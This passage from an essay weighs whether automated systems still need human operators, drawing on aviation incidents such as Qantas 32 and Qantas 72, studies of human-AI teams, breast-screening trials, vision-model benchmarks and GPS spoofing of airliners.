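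The landing calculation is harder to interpret. The crew entered nine failed systems and the maximum permitted landing weight into a laptop, which returned "no result" because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. They tried again with the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the program calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. The heavier aircraft got the shorter distance because the software added a safety margin for each failure at weights up to the maximum, but only one margin above that.

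This was partly a case of people working around a designer's error, but an automatic system would probably have used the actual weight from the start, since the aircraft's main computers already had it.

The autopilot kept working while the crew dealt with the messages. It disconnected twice on the approach, and the second time, at about 800 feet, the captain left it off and landed by hand. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres before the end of the runway, with fuel leaking near very hot brakes and an engine that would not shut down. The crew judged that evacuating by slide was more dangerous than staying aboard, so they kept the passengers on the aircraft until stairs arrived, and nobody on board was hurt.

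The crew plainly rescued a flight that the automation on board could not have saved, but it is uncertain whether an airliner built to fly itself would have needed them. The ATSB found that the aircraft was still capable of safe flight and that the crew had followed standard procedures, which are the part of the job that a machine can most easily copy. It also thought that two pilots would probably have managed without the other three. The strongest support for keeping a crew comes from their decisions to doubt the displays, to send someone to look and not to act.

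### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, automation endangered a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of the aircraft's three air-data units began sending false values to the flight-control computers. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how these values affected the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls.

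The computers compared the readings from all three units. If one of the two main readings departed sharply from the others, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false spike. But when a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers treated it as valid and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Less than three minutes later, the nose pitched down again, less violently.

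The pilots were also receiving a stream of warnings, most of them false. They judged that the aircraft might pitch down again, diverted to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop. The ATSB called their response timely and appropriate, but it also thought it very unlikely that the software fault could have led to anything worse, so Qantas 72 is weak evidence of pilots rescuing an aircraft.

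The accident is much stronger evidence that automation can introduce new errors. Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the design in the early 1990s without finding the flaw, which emerged only after more than 28 million flight hours. The same air-data unit had failed in the same way in 2006 without causing a dive. Airbus then redesigned the software for the whole fleet, as proponents of removal would expect, but only after people had been injured. An aircraft without a crew would also have needed a way to detect that its own computers had caused the dive.

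Famous rescues include the 2009 landing on the Hudson River and, outside aviation, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's judgment in 1983 that a missile warning was false. But such rescues are probably much rarer than accidents involving crew error, so they are unlikely to offset those accidents on their own. The case for keeping the operator therefore depends on rescues that nobody heard about, some of which even the crews may not have noticed.

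### What experts cannot put into words

Some defenders of the operator think that no future machine could take over the whole job. Their argument comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, on a curve that depends on their speed and lean, yet few of them could state the rule, and reading it would not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Applied to automation, the argument runs:

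- Skilled operators rely partly on knowledge that they cannot state.
- Designers can build into a machine only what somebody can state.
- So the machine will lack part of the operator's skill, and accidents will follow when that part is needed.

The NASA interviews offer some support for the first step. Pilots said they noticed when the controls felt different from normal and when a voice on the radio sounded strained. They could report that they listened for strain, but describing exactly what it sounds like is much harder. Other things they knew just hadn't been recorded. The pilots explained these readily when asked, and a designer could have asked too.

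The second step was reasonable when engineers wrote every rule by hand, but it is false for systems that learn from examples. Machines now routinely recognise faces, Polanyi's favourite example, after training on labelled photographs, and nobody has to specify what makes a face familiar. A program can similarly learn to drive or fly from recordings of skilled people without anyone extracting their rules. The argument therefore does not prove that operators are irreplaceable.

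A more modest version of the case for keeping the operator still holds, because a system can learn only from what its training data contain. If a pilot reacts to a feeling in the controls that no sensor records, the data will include the reaction but not its cause. Recordings of emergencies are also scarce and sometimes incomplete. The A380's voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and went on running after the landing, so it overwrote the crew's conversation at the time of the engine failure.

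Simulators can supply many more emergencies, but only of kinds their makers have modelled. The damage to the A380 went beyond the model its designers had used to assess a burst engine, because several fragments on different paths had cut both a system's wiring and its backup. The crew had presumably never practised for that combination either. They managed with procedures, each other's help and a general understanding of how aircraft work. A learned system would need a comparable understanding to cope with a failure missing from its training.

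## The case for designing people and machines as one system

Automation both helped and hindered the crew of Qantas 32. The autopilot kept working, but the warning display swamped them with messages. A better display would have made the same pilots more useful. People who favor designing humans and machines as one system think "human or machine?" is the wrong question, because how well people work depends on the machine, and automating one task changes the tasks that remain.

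### The substitution assumption

Advocates of designing people and machines as one system usually criticize the 1951 Fitts list. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that such "men are better at, machines are better at" lists cannot help people and machines work together. They reject the substitution assumption, which holds that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. In their view, people adapt their skills and routines to each new machine, so a designer who consults the list is comparing abilities that will change once people start using the machine.

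*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites a study of anaesthetic teams given new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The teams could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the default screen. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, set the sensors to zero and open a particular window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. The equipment created a new job, with new opportunities for error, that no list of human and machine abilities would have predicted.

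A machine can also change how carefully people do the tasks left to them. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report (Billings, 1991), discusses alarms that sound if a crew is about to take off with the aircraft wrongly set up, for example with the flaps in the wrong position. Designers meant these alarms to back up the crew's own check. Billings suggests that crews came to treat some backups as the main safeguard after the devices had worked dependably for years. In two accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not make the check, and the alarm did not sound.

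Suppose, for illustration, that crews forget to set the flaps on one take-off in 10,000 and that the alarm fails, independently, on one in 1,000. A designer who assumes that the alarm won't change how crews behave will expect crew and alarm to fail together on one take-off in 10 million. If crews who trust the alarm forget the flaps ten times as often, both will fail on one in a million. That is ten times the designer's estimate, but still a hundred times less often than crews forgot the flaps without an alarm.

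The criticism of substitution is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of what automation will do, but not to expect harm. FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a statement from the American aviation regulator, acknowledges that automatic systems removed some types of pilot error and introduced others.

### Why engineers still use the list

In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list, although they report that Fitts himself later called it "trivial and somewhat misleading". They mainly object that its critics' theories of human-machine teamwork do not help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function, and are too general for any observation to disprove. The Fitts list at least gives an answer, which broadly matches what engineers have automated.

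This complaint is fair, because somebody still has to decide whether the pilot or a computer sets the flaps. Dekker and Woods prefer to ask "how do we make them get along together?", but that question does not settle the decision.

De Winter and Dodou also discuss an objection that Nehemiah Jordan raised in 1963. Jordan argued that to compare people with machines, a designer has to describe human work in the terms used for machines. Once someone has described a task that precisely, an engineer can build a machine to do it, so the comparison will always lead to replacing the person. Fitts had accepted much of this a year earlier, writing that if no one can build a machine as good as a person at some function, that only shows how little psychologists understand the function.

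De Winter and Dodou reply that the list gives people credit for abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. That reply is weaker now that machines can learn from examples. A designer who applies the list literally will give people fewer and fewer tasks as machines improve. Anyone who wants to keep an operator in the system needs a reason that does not depend on what machines currently do badly.

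### Feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argues that the fault lies in poor feedback and not, as critics of automation thought, in too much automation. Automatic equipment does its work without showing the crew how hard it is working, so they learn of a problem only when the equipment can no longer cope.

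In 1985 one of the outer engines of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. This would normally have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting for it until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged.

Norman's other main example had a better outcome. The captain of a three-engined airliner reported it to NASA's confidential reporting system in 1987. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer said that all three engines were drawing fuel from tank 2, yet the level in tank 3 was falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, leaving one side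 about 2,000 pounds lighter than the other. The autopilot had been quietly compensating to keep the wings level.

The autopilot turned the wheel, so the information was in front of the pilots, but nobody noticed it until the second officer spoke. Norman later took part in an informal replay of the incident in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the turned wheel despite having read the report.

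Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to hold the wheel further and further over, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier. The captain delegates the flying in both cases, so Norman concludes that the danger comes from the autopilot's lack of feedback rather than from delegation.

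People can also fail to give feedback. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer had called out that they were too low and got no reply, which was usual for this captain. United Airlines had earlier tested the same situation in a simulator by having captains pretend to be incapacitated, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses the case to show that poor feedback can cause accidents even without automation. The case also makes the imagined first officer less convincing, because a human partner does not always give good feedback.

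Norman admitted that nobody knew how to build automation that would comment as usefully as a good colleague. An engineer could easily program a warning for an unusually turned wheel, but the next problem would involve a different system. Adding an alarm for every possibility would make things worse, as the crew of Qantas 32 later found. A current language model could plausibly phrase such a remark, but choosing which remark is worth making in a busy cockpit is harder.

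Norman also conceded that equipment that never failed and could handle every situation would need no operator and therefore no feedback. He attributed the trouble to automation that could take over the routine work but not the emergencies, and thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. Proponents of removing people can accept nearly all of this and choose to make the automation more intelligent. But the argument does show that the accident record of today's crews is the wrong baseline, since the same crews might do better with better feedback.

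### Human-centred automation

Billings turned similar ideas into design principles. The human operator must be in command. Command requires an active role in the work, which in turn requires a steady supply of information, including enough to monitor the automation. The automation has to behave predictably so that the operator can tell a fault from normal operation. It should also monitor the operator, because people fail too. Finally, the operator must have information about what the automation is set to do, and the automation must have information about what the operator intends. This condition was not met at Überlingen, where TCAS did not send its commands to the controller.

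The ground proximity warning system is probably aviation's best example of a machine that monitors a pilot. It warns the crew when they are flying towards the ground and leaves the manoeuvre to them. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground fell sharply after airliners began to carry the system in 1975, with some evidence that near misses had replaced them. Other changes in flying during those years could also have reduced these accidents, but a working alarm would be expected to turn crashes into near misses.

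The principles cover how a designer should treat an operator once someone else has decided to have one, but they do not show that a system needs an operator. Billings takes the pilot's command as given, because aviation law makes the pilot responsible for the flight, and says that a fully autonomous system is by definition not human-centred.

### Whether pairs beat the better partner

Many people who favour joint design also make a claim that researchers can test, which is that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers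 used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ spread of individual scores

The pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better by itself (g = −0.23). Pairs outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Pairs also did worse than the better partner alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but there were too few of those comparisons to rule out chance.

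Two tasks from one experiment show how this happens. Participants saw an AI system's answer before giving their own. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that the person's errors and the AI's errors were unrelated.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

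On both tasks, a person who always knew which answer to trust would easily have beaten either partner alone. With the birds, people came close to doing so. With the reviews, they wrongly overrode the AI more often than they corrected it, by four in every hundred reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust a machine that does it. If so, weak operators are least able to supervise the machines that outperform them most.

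*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of these AI systems were simple classifiers that predate current language models, so the 2024 figures may not describe people working with newer systems. The same three researchers have since checked this by having AI agents search for experiments on generative AI and extract the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters had measured the AI by itself. Excluding outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20.

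The losses mean that as the AI overtakes people at a task, the person's contribution tends to become negative. A pair with a better AI adviser may well still score higher than it did with a weaker one.

Both analyses have limits that matter for aircraft and power stations. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better where the experimenters had divided the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. Advocates of joint design can reasonably say that designing a system means more than showing someone an answer and asking them to judge it.

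The experiments also mostly measured average performance. An operator who makes slightly worse choices on ordinary days but prevents one disaster in a career would appear to lower performance in such data. Still, the general claim that a person and a machine together outperform either one alone is false for the arrangements researchers have mostly studied, and supporting it for a particular system requires measuring the machine by itself.

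### Breast screening in Sweden

A large medical trial seems at first to contradict these results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other, an AI system first assessed the X-ray, determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them detect suspicious areas.

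Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it. The totals include both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next round. In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer received a false alarm. The radiologists with AI support also had less reading to do.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the detection figures suggest. The percentages work out to about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.0 without. The rates of interval cancers differed much less, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without, and chance could explain that difference. So most of the additional cancers probably would not otherwise have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, but some might never have caused harm.

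The trial compares radiologists who have AI support with radiologists who do not, and at least one radiologist read every X-ray in both groups. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people with AI support also did better than people without it. The trial did not test AI alone, which might have found more or fewer than 80.5% of the cancers.

Other studies come closer to testing that. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a 2023 Swedish study in which AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a recent review, cites an analysis of more than a million examinations in which AI alone matched a single radiologist. The review cautions that most of that evidence came from old X-rays or from sets with an unusually large share of cancers.

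Researchers in Spain tested removing radiologists from part of breast cancer screening. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* covers their trial of 31,301 women, in which X-rays that the AI rated as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. According to cancer.fr, two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The researchers also ran standard double reading on the same women to check for cancers in the X-rays rated as low risk. The new approach found more cancers than standard double reading and reduced the radiologists' workload.

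Supporters of joint design recommend this kind of division of labour, but it also removes people from the low-risk X-rays. Joint design and removal are compatible when a machine can reliably identify the easy cases. A radiology department can sort its X-rays before anyone reads them, whereas an easy flight may become hard four minutes after take-off.

### Who takes the blame

Apart from any effect on safety, keeping a person in the system may also serve to shield the company that built or bought the machine from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

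Calling such an arrangement "teaming" can make it sound responsible. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims of polluting companies. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. An organisation may also be able to avoid some rights under European data protection law by having an employee approve each decision, because those rights apply only to decisions a machine makes entirely by itself.

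Hollnagel and Dekker describe how a lack of information can undermine an operator who is nominally in command. Boeing installed software on the 737 MAX that could push the nose down, but did not tell pilots or airlines about it. Two of the aircraft crashed. The pilots were legally in command, but they could not supervise a system they did not know existed.

Supporters of joint design reply that having an operator in name only violates their principles. Billings holds that the person responsible must also have an active role, adequate information and the means to monitor the machine. Someone with none of these is not in command, regardless of the law or the job description, and whoever designed the job is to blame.

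This standard is sound, but nothing in it makes a company comply. It needs a test that an outsider can apply. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. An outsider could also ask whether intervening improves the results, since the people in the hotel review experiment had full power to intervene and made the results worse. An organisation that says a human makes its system safer should be able to show how often that person overrides the machine and how often the override is right. If nobody could understand the situation and act in time, then by Billings's principles nobody is in command, and the maker should answer for the system as one without an operator.

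## Whether machines perceive as well as people

In 1951 Fitts and colleagues listed perceiving patterns of light and sound among the things people do better than machines, and the case for keeping an operator still relies on that ability. On Qantas 32, a pilot walked back into the cabin and saw fuel streaming from the wing. As machines get better at noticing such things, removing the operator prevents fewer rescues.

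Operators use their senses to recognise objects, to find and follow things in a crowded scene, and to notice when an instrument is wrong. As of late 2026, the best vision models can name the main object in a badly distorted picture about as well as people can. They are worse at searching and counting, though they are improving quickly. A machine's ability to notice a wrong instrument reading depends mostly on what other instruments it has.

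### Recognising objects

Around 2018, people were far better than machines at naming objects in blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures. Developers have since trained vision models on huge collections of web images, where blur and noise are common, so a good score on the old tests may only mean that a model has seen such pictures before. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using six invented distortions that almost never occur on the web.

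Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs of objects from 16 classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Nineteen students classified the pictures in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials. The students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and two more to click on an answer, and they earned bonuses for accuracy. The researchers also ran 58 vision models and compared the best person with the best model on each distortion.

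| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best person against best model |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | About even |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and separates the colours | About even |
| Vertical lines | Breaks the picture into bent vertical lines | About even, with people ahead at the greatest strength |
| Stickers | Covers parts with patches of other images | Model far ahead |
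| Geometric shapes | Covers parts with overlapping squares, circles and stars | Model far ahead |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares of a grid | Model far ahead |

This is a clear reversal, although comparing the best model with the best person favors the models somewhat, since there were 58 models and only 19 people. On the mosaic and glitched pictures, people still beat most of the models. The time limit of a few seconds is realistic for a driver, but not for someone studying a radar image.

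People seem to have kept an advantage on heavily blurred pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an older set of answers from people and models. The models were usually more accurate on clear pictures, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones.

Li and colleagues also trained one model on photographs with the new distortions, to check that the pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects. The model's accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on stickers and from 45% to 81% on mosaics. Engineers could use the same method against any distortion they know about, such as a particular kind of dirt on a lens, but it doesn't help with distortions nobody has thought of.

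Even when people and models are equally accurate, they tend to fail on different pictures. Researchers measure this with error consistency, written κ (kappa). Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong, and

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. In LAION-C, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to about 0.4. Xu and colleagues found that people's errors were more similar to each other than to any model's.

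Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of pictures. Chance alone would make them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If κ is 0.25, they agree on 76%, both are wrong on 8%, and at least one is right on the other 92%. Removing the person gives up the 12% of pictures that only the person gets right. Keeping the person helps with those pictures only if somebody can tell which of the two to believe, which the people judging hotel reviews could not do.

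Choosing among 16 labels is only a small part of an operator's job. Driverless cars have driven past school buses that had stopped for children, and on a battlefield the enemy disguises the objects a machine has to recognise.

### Searching and counting

Many visual tasks require looking at a scene repeatedly. For example, an inspector following one cable through a tangle has to remember which cable it is at every crossing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test of such tasks called ActiveVision.

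ActiveVision has 17 tasks with five pictures each. In some, the viewer counts things, such as closed loops in a tangle of rope. In others, the viewer follows a path and lists the labels along it, or compares shapes in different parts of the picture. A program draws the exact layout, so the right answer is certain, and an image generator then turns the drawing into something like a photograph. Zhang and colleagues chose irregular shapes, positions and curves so that no short description of a picture would be enough to answer the question.

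Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. When told not to reason first, it scored 2.4%, the same as it did without seeing the pictures. Letting it reason at length added eight points but raised the cost nearly a hundredfold.

The models undercounted, and by more as the true number grew. On three of the path tasks, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. When comparing two panels for differences, they often wrongly answered that there were none, which would be an especially serious error in a machine used to detect changes.

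Zhang and colleagues then let three AI agents write and run their own image-processing programs. Scores rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%, but each picture took the agents 12 to 15 minutes. The agents also failed to detect their programs' errors. In one maze, a program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path and drew a route through it. The agent submitted that route even though the mistake was visible in the drawing.

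These figures are probably already out of date. They don't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the year and which has done much better on a similar task. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test published in November, includes a small group of line-tracing questions. GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of them within three tries, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older model, solved 28%.

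### Why test scores differ so much

GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the 2,876 questions in HumanSightBench within three tries, the highest score of eight models. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions, also the highest score.

Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly, so people score close to 100% by design. They then removed questions that models already answered reliably. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the remaining questions are not typical of what people see, so the results don't show that the best model fails a third of the visual tasks that people find easy.

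A model might correctly answer 950 of 1,000 questions that everybody can answer. If the test's makers then throw out 900 of those 950, the model scores 50% on the remaining 100. That score shows that the model has gaps, and its wrong answers can show what kind they are, but the score doesn't show how far the model falls short of people in general.

Allowing three tries, however, raises the score, and an operator watching a runway usually gets only one. A model with an independent 30% chance on each try would solve about 66% of questions within three. In practice, successes tend to cluster on the easier questions, so GPT-6 Astra's score on a single try is probably well above 30%.

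Some tasks described as "easy for people" are tedious. One picture shows many coloured rings, and the viewer has to count those that match a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. People can get this right if they zoom in and take their time, but few operators need to count that many objects by eye.

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested the same model more broadly, on 55 existing sets of problems. They compared its scores with published human scores and, for some tasks, with those of specialist models. Higher scores are better in every row, but the rows use different measures.

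| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 | |
| Reasoning about positions in a flat image | 96.0 | 95.8 | |
| Reasoning about 3D scenes and several views | 89.6 | 94.1 | |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 | 73.1 |
| Finding objects in an image | 89.1 | | 78.4 |
| Locating the joints of a body | 75.2 | | 83.6 |
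| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | | 91.0 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting here but 27.5 on HumanSightBench, mostly because the questions were different. Rasheed and colleagues also preferred hard problems that leave room for improvement, so even the higher score may understate how well the model counts in ordinary pictures.

Other evidence suggests that counting is a real weakness for machines. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 546 photographs containing mirrors or glass, in which one object may appear several times. They chose the scenes for their reflections, not because a model had failed on them. People and models had to count the visible images of an object, the real objects, and other related quantities. Five people averaged 97.1. The best of 40 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 36.5, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8.

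The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is because it multiplies the results on four types of question. A model that averaged 80% on each type could score only about 41, though people were scored by the same rule. The mistake could also matter outside a laboratory, since a machine that counts a pedestrian and the pedestrian's reflection in a shop window as two people may brake for the reflection.

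People also did much better than models at counting objects in videos. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), twenty people gave the exact count for 90.8% of a sample of 104 videos, compared with 26.9% for the best models. The people could watch for as long as they liked, while the models processed ten frames in a single pass, so part of the difference may come from how much each saw.

### Following things that disappear

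A driver who sees a cyclist pass behind a van expects the cyclist to come out on the other side. Machines have difficulty keeping track of things that go out of sight, but the most recent result shows that they are improving quickly.

In *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) marked a point on a surface in one frame of a video and had models find the same point in another frame. GPT-6 Astra had tools to enlarge and compare parts of the frames, and it could accept or reject suggestions from dedicated tracking programs. On 2,000 problems, it located points more accurately than any of those programs.

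The difference was largest for points that left the view and returned in videos filmed from a person's head. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9 for accuracy on these points, and the best dedicated tracker scored 40.1. The trackers often labeled a returning point as still hidden. Two people who marked the points independently scored 79.3 on the same scale when compared with each other, so the model's answers matched the human answers nearly as closely as the two people's answers matched each other.

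A general model with good tools can therefore come close to people on a task that seemed to be a human speciality. The model still sometimes confused similar parts, such as the two fingers of a robot's gripper. It was also slow and somewhat expensive, processing well over 100,000 tokens (fragments of text and image) for a single point. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) lists time and cost among the remaining obstacles to using the model in the real world, even where it scores almost perfectly on isolated tests.

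### A nearly perfect score on unfamiliar games

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 appears to conflict with its trouble counting rings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9%.

That score came with a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public. In one run with hidden reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful participant on 96% of levels.

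The games require far less visual perception than ActiveVision does. GPT-6 Astra could reduce a scene to a line of notes giving the coordinates of each control and the length of each coloured bar, and plan from that. A short description loses almost nothing that matters in these games, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed their pictures to make short descriptions useless. The games also do not advance while the player thinks. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and lack the complexity of the real world.

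This suggests that GPT-6 Astra performs best when it can turn a scene into symbols without losing anything important. A control room is closer to the games because most of its information already comes as numbers and labels, while a busy street is closer to ActiveVision. Machines may therefore be able to replace people at visual tasks in some jobs long before others.

### Sensors that people lack

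Most of these tests gave a general-purpose chat model a photograph or a few frames of video. Their results are a poor guide to what a purpose-built system can perceive, because such a system usually has sensors better suited to its job than a camera.

Lidar, for example, measures distance with pulses of laser light:

distance = speed of light × time until the echo returns ÷ 2

Radar measures distance by timing an echo, so an echo that returns after 400 billionths of a second means the object is 60 metres away. A person has to judge that distance from the object's apparent size and surroundings. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching, from the change in frequency of its echo, and works in darkness and most fog. An infrared camera detects the heat of a person or animal on an unlit road.

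These advantages are greatest where chat models are weak. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did worse than specialist models on tasks that require exact measurement. Its error was about 2.3 times the specialist model's in reconstructing the shape of a scene from several views, and about 1.4 times in estimating depth. Even the specialist models had to estimate distance from images, whereas lidar measures it.

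Rasheed and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra direct an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but it showed five pins instead of four and a different lane number. A night-vision system that invented objects would be dangerous. A radar or infrared sensor can supply real information about the dark part of the scene, which reduces the need to guess.

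Purpose-built sensors also have weaknesses. Heavy rain and fog scatter a lidar's light, radar gives only a rough idea of an object's shape, and an infrared camera may not separate a person from a wall at the same temperature. Designers combine these sensors because they tend to fail in different conditions. The machine then needs a method for choosing which sensor to rely on when they disagree, and this becomes much harder when somebody is trying to make one of them give a false reading.

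### False positions in the cockpit

Airliners find their position largely from navigation satellites such as GPS, whose signals are extremely weak when they reach the aircraft. A jammer overpowers these signals, so the aircraft loses its satellite position. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals, which can make the receiver calculate a false position without any sign of a fault. Much of the interference is probably a side effect of armed forces trying to disrupt the navigation of drones and missiles.

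OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea were among the worst areas, and interference has remained a problem since. Jamming can also close a route. In April 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because the approaches it used there depended on GPS. Flights resumed once the airport had an approach that used ground-based radio beacons.

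Spoofing can also make an aircraft warn of mountains that aren't there. Early ground proximity warning systems relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. Newer systems also detect terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and height with a stored map. If spoofing gives the system a false position or height, it may calculate that a mountain lies ahead and sound a "pull up" warning, even when the aircraft is cruising far above any terrain. Some of the false data can stay in the computers after the aircraft has left the spoofed area, so a false warning may sound hours later, during the approach to another airport.

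Pilots learn to obey a terrain warning at once, because with a real mountain ahead there is no time to investigate. To reject a false one safely, they need good evidence from a source that does not use the satellites. They can compare the satellite position with the distance to radio beacons, or with the inertial system, which works out position by adding up the aircraft's own movements. They can also check the radio altimeter, look outside or ask a controller where the aircraft appears on radar. A clock that suddenly jumps is another clue, since aircraft often take the time from the same satellites.

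Airlines brief crews on where to expect spoofing, and some tell them to disconnect satellite data from the navigation computers beforehand. Some also tell crews to switch off the look-ahead warning, which removes protection against real mountains as well. Crews who have heard many false warnings may become slower to obey a real one, much as the crews Billings described came to rely on an alarm that had always worked.

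A crew that ignores a false order to climb seldom prevents an accident, because most unnecessary climbs would end safely, though one might bring the aircraft near another above it. But an automatic system that flew the avoidance manoeuvre itself, using the same false position, would do worse than a crew that checked.

A machine with independent sensors could make most of the same checks. Suppose an inertial system drifts at most two nautical miles an hour. Three hours into a flight, the aircraft must be within six miles of its inertial position. If the satellite position jumps 60 miles, a program that continuously compares the two can reject it immediately, while a busy crew might take a minute to notice.

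A careful spoofer could start from the true GPS position and move the false one away from it at only one mile an hour. The difference between the GPS and inertial positions might then stay within the inertial system's normal drift for the whole flight, and a crew comparing the two would miss it too. Radio beacons that measure distance to a few tenths of a mile would expose it. Over hilly country, a program could also detect it by comparing the rise and fall of the ground, measured by a radio altimeter, with a stored map. Cruise missiles navigated this way before GPS was in general use.

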